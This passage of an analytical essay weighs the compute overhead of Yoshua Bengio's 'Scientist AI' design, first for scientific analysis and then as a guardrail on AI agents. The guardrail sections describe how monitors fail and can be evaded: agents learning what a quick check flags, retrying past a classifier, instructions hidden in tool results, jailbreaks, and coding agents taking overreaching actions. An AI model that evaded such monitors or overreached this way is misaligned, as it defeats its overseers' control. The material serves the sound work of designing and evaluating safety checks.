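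Experiments could settle part of the dispute. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with conventional models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which costs far less but loses the mathematical guarantee. Bengio reports that the benchmark scores of most open models drop after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A fine-tuned Scientist AI's scores could therefore exaggerate how much performance is lost to its safety design. Neither experiment would measure k unless LawZero also recorded the compute used for each answer.

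LawZero's public statement in July, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), went further than Bengio had in April, concluding that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The claim rests on the 2026 paper's argument about coordinated false answers, from which LawZero infers that training a more accurate Predictor also makes it safer. This claim is about what training rewards. It includes no figure for run-time overhead and is compatible with any value of k. The system described in the statement also uses some computation to run separate auditable code for searches and tools, and a guardrail that checks each answer.

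### The objection that it will come too late

In the notes to the interview, Wiblin summarizes the critics' main practical objection that frontier capabilities advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. This objection concerns Scientist AI's starting position and would apply even if k were 1.

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview. Bengio expected government money to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon, and said that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. If that means $3.5 billion, LawZero had raised a hundredth of what it needed. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is about 34 months behind them in training scale, and one with a tenth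 is about 17 months behind.

Better algorithms narrow the gap for a latecomer who can use them. If they make training six times as efficient each year, the leaders' effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, and a developer with equally good algorithms but a hundredth of their compute is only about 16 months behind. With a tenth of their compute, it is 8 months behind. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so LawZero's true lag probably lies between these figures and the earlier ones. An inference overhead of k = 2 adds only 4 or 5 months to that lag, so money for training is a larger obstacle for LawZero than a small run-time overhead.

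A leading company that adopted the design would already have the chips and methods, so its main considerations would be k and the cost of switching. LawZero's plan depends on this, since Bengio wants to use a proof of concept to persuade companies or governments to pay for the large version. But Epoch AI also finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so a year spent on the proof of concept makes the full-scale test 3.5 times as expensive.

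Bengio answers the timing objection by proposing to produce something useful at every stage. An early version might not meet the conditions of the theorem but could still serve as a guardrail on existing models, reducing some risk while work on the full design continued. He also argues that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe justifies the attempt, and that the cost is a small fraction of what companies already spend. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it gives no reason for a company to bear the overhead alone, since it would pay the full cost and receive only part of the benefit.

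Wiblin suggested that a company losing under the current approach might gamble on a different one, since it has less to lose and could leap ahead if the new approach worked. Bengio found this plausible but named no candidate. Such a company would have to believe that Scientist AI is more capable, because an equally good but somewhat slower design would leave it further behind.

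## Scientific work that can wait for an answer

Scientists are among the customers most likely to accept a slow answer. Their next step often takes days or months, so an extra hour of computing adds little delay. A laboratory can also use one answer to decide how to spend far more money than the computation costs. The acceptable overhead depends on the experiment.

### What a thousandfold slowdown costs

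Two methods for analyzing gravitational waves differ in running time by a factor of about 700. *Ab Initio Real-Time Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation* (Yallup, Prathaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that infers the properties of two merging neutron stars in a median of 726 seconds on one chip. A trained network called DINGO-BNS does a similar job in about one second on comparable hardware. If we round the sampler's time up to 1,000 seconds and assume that the chip rents for $3 an hour, a run of the sampler costs 83 cents and a run of the network costs less than a tenth of a cent.

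Suppose that a failed laboratory experiment wastes $5,000 in materials and staff time. A more accurate but slower answer is worth buying when

Δp · L > c_slow − c_fast

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of failure, L is the loss from a failure, and the right-hand side is the extra cost of computing. In this example, the sampler has to prevent only one failure in about 6,000 experiments. Both prices are invented, but the conclusion survives large errors in them. With chips ten times as expensive and experiments a tenth as costly, preventing one failure in 60 would be enough.

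If the two answers are equally accurate, Δp is zero and the laboratory gets only the visible search for the extra 83 cents. That would add less than 0.02 percent to the cost of the experiment, so a laboratory that valued the safety property could easily afford it.

A large overhead is affordable here because the fast answer costs so little. If a reasoning model needed $2 of computing to answer a harder question, a thousandfold overhead would raise the cost to $2,000, and the sampler would have to prevent about 40 failures in every 100 experiments to justify the expense.

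The same applies to time. One round of research is one experiment plus one answer. The table shows how much longer a round takes if the answer takes 1,000 seconds instead of one second.

| Length of the experiment | Length of the round with the slow answer, relative to the fast one |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0004 |
| 1 day | 1.01 |
| 1 hour | 1.28 |
| 10 minutes | 2.66 |
| 10 seconds | 92 |

A laboratory that runs one experiment a month would lose about three hours and twenty minutes a year.

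### Choosing the next experiment

Bengio and colleagues describe research with a Scientist AI as a cycle. The system samples theories from the posterior and looks for an experiment whose outcome would help tell them apart. People then carry out the experiment or simulate it, the new data change the posterior, and the cycle starts again. The researchers argue that this doesn't require an agent, because the system only estimates probabilities and samples from them.

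The value of an experiment is its expected information gain, the amount by which its outcome should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

I(e) = Σ P(T) · P(y | T, e) · log₂ [P(y | T, e) / P(y | e)]

Here e is the experiment, y an outcome and T a theory, and the sum runs over all theories and outcomes. P(y | e) is the probability of outcome y, averaged over the theories.

In the river example, the posterior after the alarm was 0.40 for a factory discharge, 0.30 for sensor drift and 0.30 for rain, or 1.57 bits of uncertainty. Testing the water with a handheld meter the next day would remove 0.37 bits on average, since all three explanations allow either result. If a technician could instead dip the sensor in a reference solution and learn for certain whether it had drifted, that would remove 0.88 bits, so it would be the better experiment to do first.

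Real laboratories have too many possible experiments to score one by one. Bengio and colleagues propose training an experiment generator, a network that more often suggests experiments that should yield more information. A second network learns to estimate the information gain. To make training examples for this second network, the system draws an experiment, a theory relevant to it, and an outcome the theory predicts, then uses its own probabilities to compute the logarithm in the formula.

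Without these networks, comparing 1,000 experiments under 100 theories with 10 outcomes each would take a million probability estimates. At 1,000 seconds each, they would keep one chip busy for 32 years. Even a laboratory that can wait a month therefore can't use a slow sampler for every step. It could screen the experiments with networks and use the sampler only for the posterior over theories and for rechecking a short list.

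The slower computation is worth using for the posterior because an error there can mislead the laboratory even when the experiment goes well. Suppose a network nearly misses the discharge, giving it a probability of 0.02 and giving rain and a sensor fault 0.49 each. If the technician then finds that the sensor is sound, the probability of rain rises to 96 percent, and the investigation might end there. With the correct posterior, the same finding would make the discharge the most likely explanation, at 57 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates so that it at least considers those, but this would not help with a theory that nobody has thought of.

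### Networks and samplers on the same data

*From Mice to Trains* (Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained network with MCMC on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Each graph had 30 points of two types, A and B. The task was to infer from the links the probability of a link between two A points, between two B points, and between an A and a B.

Training the network took 38.85 minutes, after which it analysed 500 test graphs in 0.92 seconds. MCMC took 33.43 minutes for the same 500, or about four seconds per graph. At these speeds, training a network saves computing time only if a scientist has more than about 580 graphs to analyse.

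The two methods gave similar estimates, and both were well calibrated for each of the three probabilities. Only MCMC was well calibrated for the log-likelihood, which measures how well the three values together fit the observed graph. Jedhoff and colleagues expected this difference because the network learned from simulated examples and never used the likelihood directly in training. A Scientist AI weighs theories by their fit to the data, so a similar error could distort its choice between them even if each estimate looked sound.

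The comparison was possible only because Jedhoff and colleagues had simplified the problem. The original version had a fourth parameter, which made links more likely between points with a common neighbour, and nobody could write down a usable likelihood for it. The same was true of their more realistic problems, including one about how mice exchange gut microbes when they meet. Ordinary MCMC can't run without a likelihood, so being willing to wait longer doesn't help with these problems.

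The time difference is far larger in *SlotFlow* (Houba, Giarda and Speri, 2025). Its network receives a noisy signal made of up to ten overlapping waves and infers the number of waves and the strength, phase and frequency of each. This takes about 13 milliseconds. Houba and colleagues estimate that SMC with 1,000 candidates would take about an hour, with a range of half an hour to two hours, and that a form of MCMC that can add and remove waves would take three to six hours. Training the network took about 190 hours on four chips.

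The network is faster than MCMC but less precise. On a test signal with three waves, its frequency estimates centred on the right values, but their uncertainty ranges were two to three times as wide as those from MCMC. Precision usually improves with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so matching MCMC's precision by collecting more data would take four to nine times as many measurements. If each measurement takes a day, running MCMC for a few hours is much quicker than collecting the extra data.

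The network also assigned nearly all the probability to there being three waves, while MCMC left some for four or more. Houba and colleagues trained the network to identify the most probable number, and it was right in 99.85 percent of 10,000 tests. But a scientist who wanted to know whether a faint fourth source might exist would learn more from MCMC.

### Fast alerts and slower analysis

Astronomers need both kinds of answer for the same event. Detectors in the United States, Italy and Japan pick up gravitational waves, ripples in space from colliding black holes and neutron stars. A collision involving a neutron star can also produce light, and astronomers have the best chance of seeing it if they quickly learn where to point their telescopes.

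According to NASA's *Gravitational Wave Network*, a preliminary gravitational-wave alert goes out within 1 to 10 minutes, a version checked by people after 4 to 24 hours, and a refined map of the source's position after about 1 to 7 days. LIGO's *Data Analysis* gives improved results from deeper computation as one reason for sending an update.

Some of the fast answers come from conventional algorithms rather than neural networks. For collisions, a specialised algorithm called BAYESTAR produces the first map (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026, *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy*). Neural networks have recently come into use alongside it. Chatterjee, one of the developers, reports that a network called Aframe detected 23 black-hole collisions in real time between late August and mid-November 2025. Another network,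 AMPLFI, has supplied rapid estimates of position and mass. In simulated tests, its maps were as good as BAYESTAR's (Marx, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025, *Likelihood-free inference for gravitational-wave data analysis and public alerts*).

A sampler then repeats the analysis more thoroughly. Results from the Bilby software arrive an hour or more after the first estimates, and the alert system publishes the updated masses alongside the originals. For new entries in the permanent catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (2026) describes using both nested sampling in Bilby and another sampling program, RIFT. Nested sampling keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly replaces the worst-fitting ones with better ones. It is an explicit sampler in the sense used here, and astronomers rely on it for results that other scientists will use for years.

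Better samplers are shrinking the gap. One earlier analysis of a neutron-star collision observed in 2017 took about 11 hours on 560 processor cores. Yallup and colleagues analysed the same event in 1,090 seconds on one chip, or in 125 seconds after compressing the data. These times exclude about three minutes of one-off software preparation. Faster hardware helped, as did recalculating the slow-to-compute part of the predicted signal only when a proposal changed something that affects it, such as the masses. The steps of the search still ran in outer code.

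A network has little advantage in total computation for such rare events. If training takes three days on one chip and the network saves 725 seconds per event, the time saved equals the training time after about 360 events. NASA expects about five alerts a year for pairs of neutron stars in the next observing run, and at that rate 360 events would take about 70 years. A change in the detectors, their noise or the model of the signal may also require new training. Astronomers still have reason to train the network, because they need the answer within minutes.

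A steady flow of data rules out a sampler only if events arrive faster than it can process them. *GenSBI* recommends trained networks for sciences in which observations keep arriving, such as gravitational-wave astronomy. NASA's forecast for all types of collision adds up to 536 alerts a year, or one every 16 hours on average, and a sampler that takes 12 minutes per event can easily keep up. Future detectors will find many more events and record each for longer, so they will need much more computing capacity.

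### Checking the answer

A scientist with extra time can also check a sampler before relying on it, for example by running it again from different starting points and comparing the results. Yallup and colleagues did this with three random seeds, and also compared the short runs with longer ones. Disagreement would have shown that the sampler had not converged, but the runs could agree and still all miss the same explanation.

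Simulation-based calibration, a stronger check, tests the sampler on simulated cases with known answers. Yallup and colleagues ran it on 100 simulated collisions, which took about 20 hours on one chip at 12 minutes each. Their sampler passed, but a version that didn't treat the computationally demanding parameters separately failed badly, giving ranges that were much too narrow for every parameter. Explicit samplers can therefore be as overconfident as networks, and a laboratory that can wait a day has time to run this check. Even a sampler that passes may fail on real data if the simulations leave out something important.

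Scientists can also check and correct a network through importance sampling, which uses a sampler's scoring step. The network draws candidates, and the code weights each one by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability with which the network proposed it. Candidates that the network proposes too rarely therefore receive larger weights. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) notes that the results converge on the exact posterior as the number of draws grows, if the network's proposals overlap sufficiently with that posterior.

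This check can reveal that a network nearly missed the factory discharge, but it can fail to do so if there are too few draws. In 500 draws, the network would propose the discharge about 10 times, and the weights would raise the discharge's share from 2 percent to the correct 40. The weights would be so uneven that the effective sample size would be only 12 percent of the number of draws, a clear warning that the network was wrong. With only ten draws, however, there is an 82 percent chance that none is a discharge. All the weights would then be equal, and the network would receive a perfect score.

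*BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 38 collisions of heavy objects. For 29 of them, the effective sample size was more than 1 percent of the draws, which was enough to give reliable results in 3 minutes to 1.5 hours. Sampling was much less efficient for the other nine, and runs could take up to 35 hours. An astronomer preparing a catalogue can wait that long for the difficult cases, but it is too long for a telescope operator responding to an alert.

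A Scientist AI would often have a weaker version of this check. Astronomers can calculate the likelihood from a physical model of the signal and the measured noise, but for broader questions, Bengio and colleagues expect the trained network to estimate it. Importance sampling would then correct the proposals to match the network's estimates, and any error in those estimates would remain.

### Where there is no time to wait

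Some experiments need an answer while they are still running. Houba and colleagues give the example of brain research in which the equipment records neurons and adjusts its stimulation to their activity in real time. MCMC is usually too slow for this, and no reasonable spending on computing would make an answer that takes 1,000 seconds useful.

Automation can also remove the slack from laboratory work. Suppose a robot completes an experiment in ten minutes. With the slow sampler, the robot spends more time waiting than working, and a rival laboratory with a one-second network completes 2.66 rounds for every round the slower laboratory completes. If 80 percent of the slower laboratory's experiments give useful results, the rival gets more useful results per day as long as more than 30 percent of its own experiments do. The rival may then publish first despite choosing worse experiments.

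The slower laboratory could plan ten experiments at a time, so that one sampler run covers 100 minutes of robot work. It would then take only about 17 percent longer than the rival to complete the same number of experiments. But the later experiments in each batch could not build on the earlier ones, and some would turn out to be unnecessary.

Related work may need quick answers even when the main analysis can wait. LISA, a planned space-based gravitational-wave detector, will record tens of thousands of overlapping signals at once. One program took about seven days on four chips and a dozen conventional processors to analyse simulated LISA data. Houba and colleagues accept that this analysis isn't urgent, but they want fast networks for the scientists who will explore the results, try other assumptions and update individual sources.

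Automated research may also make too many queries for a sampler, even if no single answer is urgent. A million one-second queries a day would keep about 12 chips busy and cost about $830 a day at the assumed rental price. At 1,000 seconds each, the same queries would need nearly 11,600 chips and cost about $830,000 a day. A research group with that many queries would have to choose a few to send to the sampler, and the program that chooses them would have to be fast.

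## Guardrails and oversight checks

A guardrail has to assess an output or action before it takes effect, so its overhead adds to that of the system it checks. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail on its own answers and on the actions of other AI systems. Sampling is especially demanding for a guardrail because the most serious harms are rare, and a sampler may need many draws to encounter one. Developers have published measured overheads for safety checks on their products, which give some idea of how much overhead they will accept.

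### The rule and its cost

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a rule for deciding whether to release a prediction. The designers first describe a harmful event, H. The system estimates the answer, q, and then estimates the probability of H twice, once assuming that it releases q and once assuming that it withholds it. The rule takes the difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q)

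Here Q is the Predictor, c is the context, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The system counts a negative Δ as zero and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α.

Suppose someone asks how likely a bank is to fail this year, and H is the event that savers lose money. If the system estimates that the probability of H is 1 percent if it withholds its forecast and 2 percent if it publishes it, Δ is 0.70. This exceeds an α of 0.2, so the system withholds the forecast.

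The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a simpler rule than the 2026 paper's, blocking an output if it is too likely to violate any plausible reading of the safety instructions. The comparison in the 2026 rule isolates the harm that the answer adds. A rule based on the total probability of harm could block most questions from an emergency room, where harm is likely whatever the system does. But the 2026 rule treats withholding as the cautious choice. A doctor who needs a dose within a minute may be worse off without an answer, and the 2026 paper leaves the threshold for such cases to separate analysis. An agent halfway through a task also needs a safe default action, since stopping may do damage.

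The paper does not give the number of network runs the rule takes, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose each of the three estimates averages over 16 sets of five statements from the Explainer. As in the earlier system 2 example, each set takes one Explainer generation and six Predictor calls. Each estimate then takes 16 generations and 96 calls, so the whole rule takes 48 generations and 288 calls. With single-pass answers, the rule would take three Predictor calls.

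A forecast takes more computation when publishing it can change the outcome, because the system looks for a prediction that stays correct after people react to it. Suppose the bank has a 3 percent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing 3 percent would cause withdrawals that raise the chance to 5 percent, publishing 5 percent would raise it to 6 percent, and the sequence would settle at 7 percent. Each step needs a new estimate, so if the system stops after five estimates, at 6.75 percent, the total rises to 672 Predictor calls and 112 Explainer generations.

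The guardrail doesn't need to estimate an answer first when it checks another AI's output. The two harm estimates take 192 Predictor calls and 32 Explainer generations. If each statement is 20 tokens long, the Explainer writes 3,200 tokens and the Predictor reads about 3,840, assuming it stores the shared context instead of rereading it. The total is about 14 times the length of a 500-token chat reply, so with networks of equal size, checking every reply this way would take roughly 14 times as much compute as writing it.

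### Estimating rare harms

Sixteen sets of statements may be far too few for a rare harm. The simplest way to estimate a probability p is to simulate N outcomes and count the harmful ones. The standard error of the resulting fraction is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error e, and solving for N gives

N = (1 − p) / (p · e²)

For a harm with a probability of 0.001 and a relative error of 10 percent, N is 99,900. About 100 of those outcomes would be harmful, and the rest would contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Estimating a harm with a probability of one in a million at the same relative error would take about 100 million outcomes.

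The Predictor can reduce this number because it returns probabilities. The system can sample explanations, use the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if each one is true, and average the results, without simulating whether the harm occurs. The number of samples needed then depends on how much the probability of harm varies between explanations. The table gives three invented cases, all with an overall probability of harm of 0.001.

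| How the harm arises | Samples needed for 10 percent error | Chance that 16 samples miss the dangerous explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Half the explanations give a probability of 0.0005 and half give 0.0015 | 25 | Almost none |
| One explanation in 100 gives 0.1 and the rest give zero | 9,900 | 85% |
| One explanation in 1,000 makes the harm certain and the rest give zero | 99,900 | 98% |

In the last case, averaging probabilities is no better than counting outcomes. With 16 samples, the system will usually estimate the probability of harm at zero and approve the action. If it draws the dangerous explanation once, its estimate will be about 6 percent, which is more than 60 times too high.

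Importance sampling can help if the system can identify the dangerous explanation in advance. The system then draws that explanation more often than its probability implies and gives each draw less weight to correct for this. If the explanation has a probability of one in a thousand and the system draws it half the time, each of those draws gets a weight of 0.002, and about 100 samples are enough for a 10 percent error.

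The method fails when the sampler misses one of several dangers. Suppose two dangerous explanations each have a probability of 0.0005, and the sampler draws one of them half the time but the other only once in 200,000 draws. A few hundred samples will almost always give an estimated harm of about 0.0005, half the true value. The samples will agree closely, so the operator will see no sign of the error in the results.

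With only five statements, the system could also avoid random draws. Five true-or-false statements have 32 combinations. Computing the probabilities of all 32 takes 31 Predictor calls, and estimating the harm under each takes another 32. The total of 63 is less than the 96 calls in the sampling example, and this method can't miss a combination by chance. However, it covers only one set of statements, so the missed-mountain problem from the 2025 paper remains. If the Explainer never generates a statement that a folder holds the only copy of a company's records, no amount of sampling over the other statements will reveal the danger of deleting it.

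Random error also affects the comparison between releasing and withholding. If the two harm estimates are independent and each has a relative error of 10 percent, the error in Δ is about 0.14. With α at 0.1, the guardrail would block a completely harmless action 24 percent of the time. Using the same explanations for both estimates would cancel much of this error, because an unusual draw would affect both.

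The designers must also decide how small a risk the guardrail should detect. To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues set a floor and treat any smaller probability as equal to it. If the floor is one in a thousand, an action that raises the chance of disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a Δ of zero. A lower floor would detect this action, but the system would need reliable estimates of much smaller probabilities.

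### Checks before an action and reviews after it

A blocking check delays an output or action until the check is finished. A later review lets the action go ahead and examines the record afterwards, so it adds no waiting time and can run when chips are idle. It can still limit the damage if someone can undo the action, but it cannot make a leaked password secret again.

The time available for a blocking check depends on what it delays. The following budgets are rough estimates.

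| Output or action | Time available | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | Up to half a second before the first words, then continuous checking | Small classifier |
| Routine action by a coding agent | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | Small classifier |
| Suspicious action by a coding agent | Several seconds | Written reasoning or a short sampler run |
| Irreversible action with high stakes | Minutes to hours | Long sampler run and a human reviewer |

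A classifier here is a model that sorts text or actions into harmful and harmless. In chat, it can check a reply while the main model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads each new batch of tokens together with the user's question and can stop the reply partway through. A guardrail that needs the complete reply would delay it more. At 100 tokens a second, a user would wait five seconds for a 500-token reply to finish before the check could begin.

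A coding agent writes and runs programs on a user's computer, often through hundreds of actions. If each action takes 10 seconds, a developer who accepts a 5 percent slowdown can spend half a second checking each one. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured a median time of 120 milliseconds for one classifier, which would slow this agent by 1.2 percent. The two harm estimates in the Scientist AI rule would take a little over a second if all 32 Explainer generations ran in parallel at 100 tokens a second each. Checking every action this way would slow the agent by more than 10 percent, so the developer could use the rule for suspicious actions but not routine ones.

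An irreversible action can justify much more computation. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the two harm estimates cost about 3.5 cents with 16 explanations and would cost about $3.50 with 1,600, which is negligible compared with the loss of a production database. Using 1,600 explanations would also reduce the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand explanation from 98 to 20 percent, provided the Explainer can generate it.

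Anthropic already separates actions partly by whether someone can undo them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and in-project edits skip the classifier, because reading changes nothing and users can review edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

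Being able to undo an action can matter more than checking it first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests YoloFS, a system that lets a coding agent reverse its changes without an approval step. The agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs without a reversal, 33 did. The difference may partly reflect how easy the problems were to notice, but the result suggests that a developer can sometimes replace a blocking check with a reliable way to undo actions.

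Later review is also suited to harms that build up gradually. The 2026 paper distinguishes the threshold for one release from a limit on the risk of the whole deployment, because many acceptable releases could together do serious harm. Suppose the designers allow the deployment to double the odds of a harm, which raises the log-odds by about 0.7. If a million releases shared this allowance equally and their effects were additive, each could contribute only 0.0000007. No practical sampler could measure a difference that small, but a review of complete records could look for patterns across releases.

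### Sending only some cases to the slow check

Developers can reduce the average overhead with a cascade, in which a quick check examines every case and passes the suspicious ones to a slower check. Take the cost of the quick check as 1, and let k be the total cost of a case that also gets the slow check. If a fraction f of cases goes to the slow check, the average cost is

(1 − f) · 1 + f · k = 1 + f(k − 1)

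With k = 100 and f = 1 percent, the cascade uses on average 1.99 times as much compute as the quick check alone, although an escalated case still takes 100 times as much. At f = 8.5 percent, the average rises to 9.4 times.

The formula matches the results of a system that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic. The slow classifier used about three times as much compute as the quick one and examined about 10 percent of traffic. Escalated cases went through both, so k was 4 and average compute was 1.3 times that of the quick classifier alone. The quick classifier should then account for 1 / 1.3, or 77 percent, of the total, which is the share they report.

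Their later system replaced the quick classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produces while writing its reply. For one open model, they estimate a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Nearly all of such a cascade's compute goes to the cases it escalates, so the choice of f largely determines the overhead.

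The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) has two thresholds and sends only cases that score between them to the slower model. Widening the gap sends more cases to that model and uses more compute. The increase can be abrupt when most scores are close to zero. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a toxic-text classifier with a threshold of 0.15. Escalating texts that scored from 0.10 to 0.20 gave a processing time of 59 milliseconds. Widening the range to 0 to 0.30 sent most texts to the next stage and raised the time to 75 milliseconds. A guardrail for rare harms would have an even lower threshold, so its quick check would need to separate small probabilities from very small ones.

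Existing probes would escalate too much traffic for the Scientist AI rule. Cunningham and colleagues' probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the slower classifier. If each escalated case used 14 times as much compute as the original reply, the guardrail would add 77 percent to the service's compute. Escalating 1 percent of traffic would add 14 percent, and keeping the addition to 1 percent would mean escalating only about one reply in 1,400.

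### What deployed checks cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of the overhead a developer's safety check has added. They screen for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and focus on those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Exstill* (2026), the first version reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent and increased inference compute by 23.7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues write that this overhead and a 0.38 percent refusal rate on production traffic made the system less practical to deploy.

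They then compared four designs. The table includes a rough estimate of the overhead each design adds to the guarded model, obtained by scaling the original 23.7 percent by the design's relative compute.

| Design | Cost relative to earlier design (%) | Estimated overhead (%) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 24 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
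| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 36 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The estimate of 0.8 percent agrees with Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, which reports about 1 percent additional compute. The final system used the least compute and also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, although that rate is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Part of the saving came from more efficient models and software. Updating the slow classifier alone cut its compute to a third.

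Anthropic reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises inference costs by about 25 percent, and that its best alternative, which reuses the main model's computation, adds only as much compute as one extra layer of the network. A Scientist AI guardrail that reused computation this way would lose some independence, because it would depend on how the guarded model represents the harm.

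These figures suggest that a developer will readily accept an overhead of about 1 percent on all traffic and will work hard to avoid one of 24 percent. Agents are a partial exception. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using inference in the external deployment of its Astra model for misalignment, even though OpenAI says this takes significant compute. It also reports that OpenAI runs its Safety Reasoner, a slower model that reasons about whether content is allowed, on cases that quick classifiers select, and sometimes runs it after the reply to avoid delaying it.

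The overhead of a check is easier to justify when the check replaces something slower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company would stop charging users on most subscription plans for the classifier's extra tokens. Anthropic has a clear commercial reason to do this, since the classifier removes most of the interruptions that used to require a person. Among its business customers, auto-mode users completed about 25 percent more code submissions, though teams that were already more productive may have been more likely to adopt it. A Scientist AI guardrail with a larger overhead might also be affordable if it let companies automate work that people now check.

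### Missed harms and false alarms

Lowering a guardrail's threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Claude Code's auto mode manages this tradeoff in two stages. In the first, a model gives a yes-or-no answer without written reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again with written reasoning.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (%) | Real overreaching actions missed (%) | Synthetic data thefts missed (%) |
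|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic found that in these cases the slower stage usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, but the errors show that extra reasoning can make a guardrail more permissive. A slow check in a Scientist AI cascade could overrule correct warnings in the same way.

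When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a guardrail with auto mode's error rates would block about 48 harmless actions for every dangerous one it caught. If the classifier checked 200 of an agent's actions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 55 percent. This is tolerable because auto mode gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it try another way, so a false alarm usually adds one retry instead of stopping the whole task.

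Better instructions can reduce both missed violations and false alarms without a larger sampler. Beno, who works for Agent Approve, a company in this field, tested models on synthetic actions against a set of written rules. When each rule came with examples and counterexamples, the share of violations one model caught rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent, and its false alarms fell from 30.6 to 4.8 percent of 252 harmless actions. A thousand checks cost $0.46, so each check cost about a seventy-fifth of the 3.5 cents estimated for the Scientist AI rule.

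How well a guardrail performs also depends on how obvious the danger is. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In one of the test sets in *Shall We Approve?*, however, auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9 percent of dangerous tasks and blocked their harmless counterparts at the same rate, so it failed to distinguish between them.

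This result is the best argument in these tests for a guardrail that predicts consequences, as Scientist AI is supposed to. A short command can look routine and still destroy something valuable because of facts elsewhere on the computer. But more accurate predictions would help only if the guardrail had access to those facts. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of files or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes this material because an attacker could hide instructions in it. LawZero's plan to treat such text as a claim made by a source might let a guardrail process it more safely, though the 2026 paper leaves tests of this defence to future work.

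### How capable the guardrail must be

The 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the AI can't easily get around it. A weaker guardrail might approve a dangerous plan because it cannot foresee the consequences. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If a guardrail misses 5 percent of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one of 20 attempts through. A limit of three attempts would reduce that chance to 14 percent. Auto mode hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

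Current products often use a smaller model to guard a larger one. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 guards the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. This can work because recognizing instructions for a known type of weapon is easier than producing them, and Anthropic can train the classifier on many examples. The 2025 requirement concerns capability, so a smaller network could meet it if it predicted harm better. That is harder when the kind of harm is new or the agent is actively looking for something its guardrail will miss.

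An explicit sampler could make up some of the difference by letting a small network consider more explanations before deciding, but it cannot supply knowledge the network lacks. If only the guarded AI understands a new attack method, the guardrail may run for hours without considering it.

Developers can also limit how much an agent's arguments influence the guardrail. Auto mode's classifier does not receive the agent's explanations of its own actions, and Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor does receive the Explainer's arguments but evaluates them statement by statement. This gives the Predictor more information, but a misleading argument could influence the result.

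A cascade weakens the protection because the slow, more capable check examines only the actions that the quick check has flagged. An agent that learned what the quick check flags could avoid triggering it. Sending a random 0.1 percent of unflagged actions to the slow check would add about 1.4 percent to the cost of the service, based on the earlier estimate that a slow check costs 14 times as much as a reply. If an agent took 1,000 harmful actions that the quick check missed, this random audit would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them. A single missed action would have only a 0.1 percent chance of being audited, so a developer would also need a fixed rule that sends every irreversible, high-stakes action to the slow check.

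## Regulation, agreements and public money

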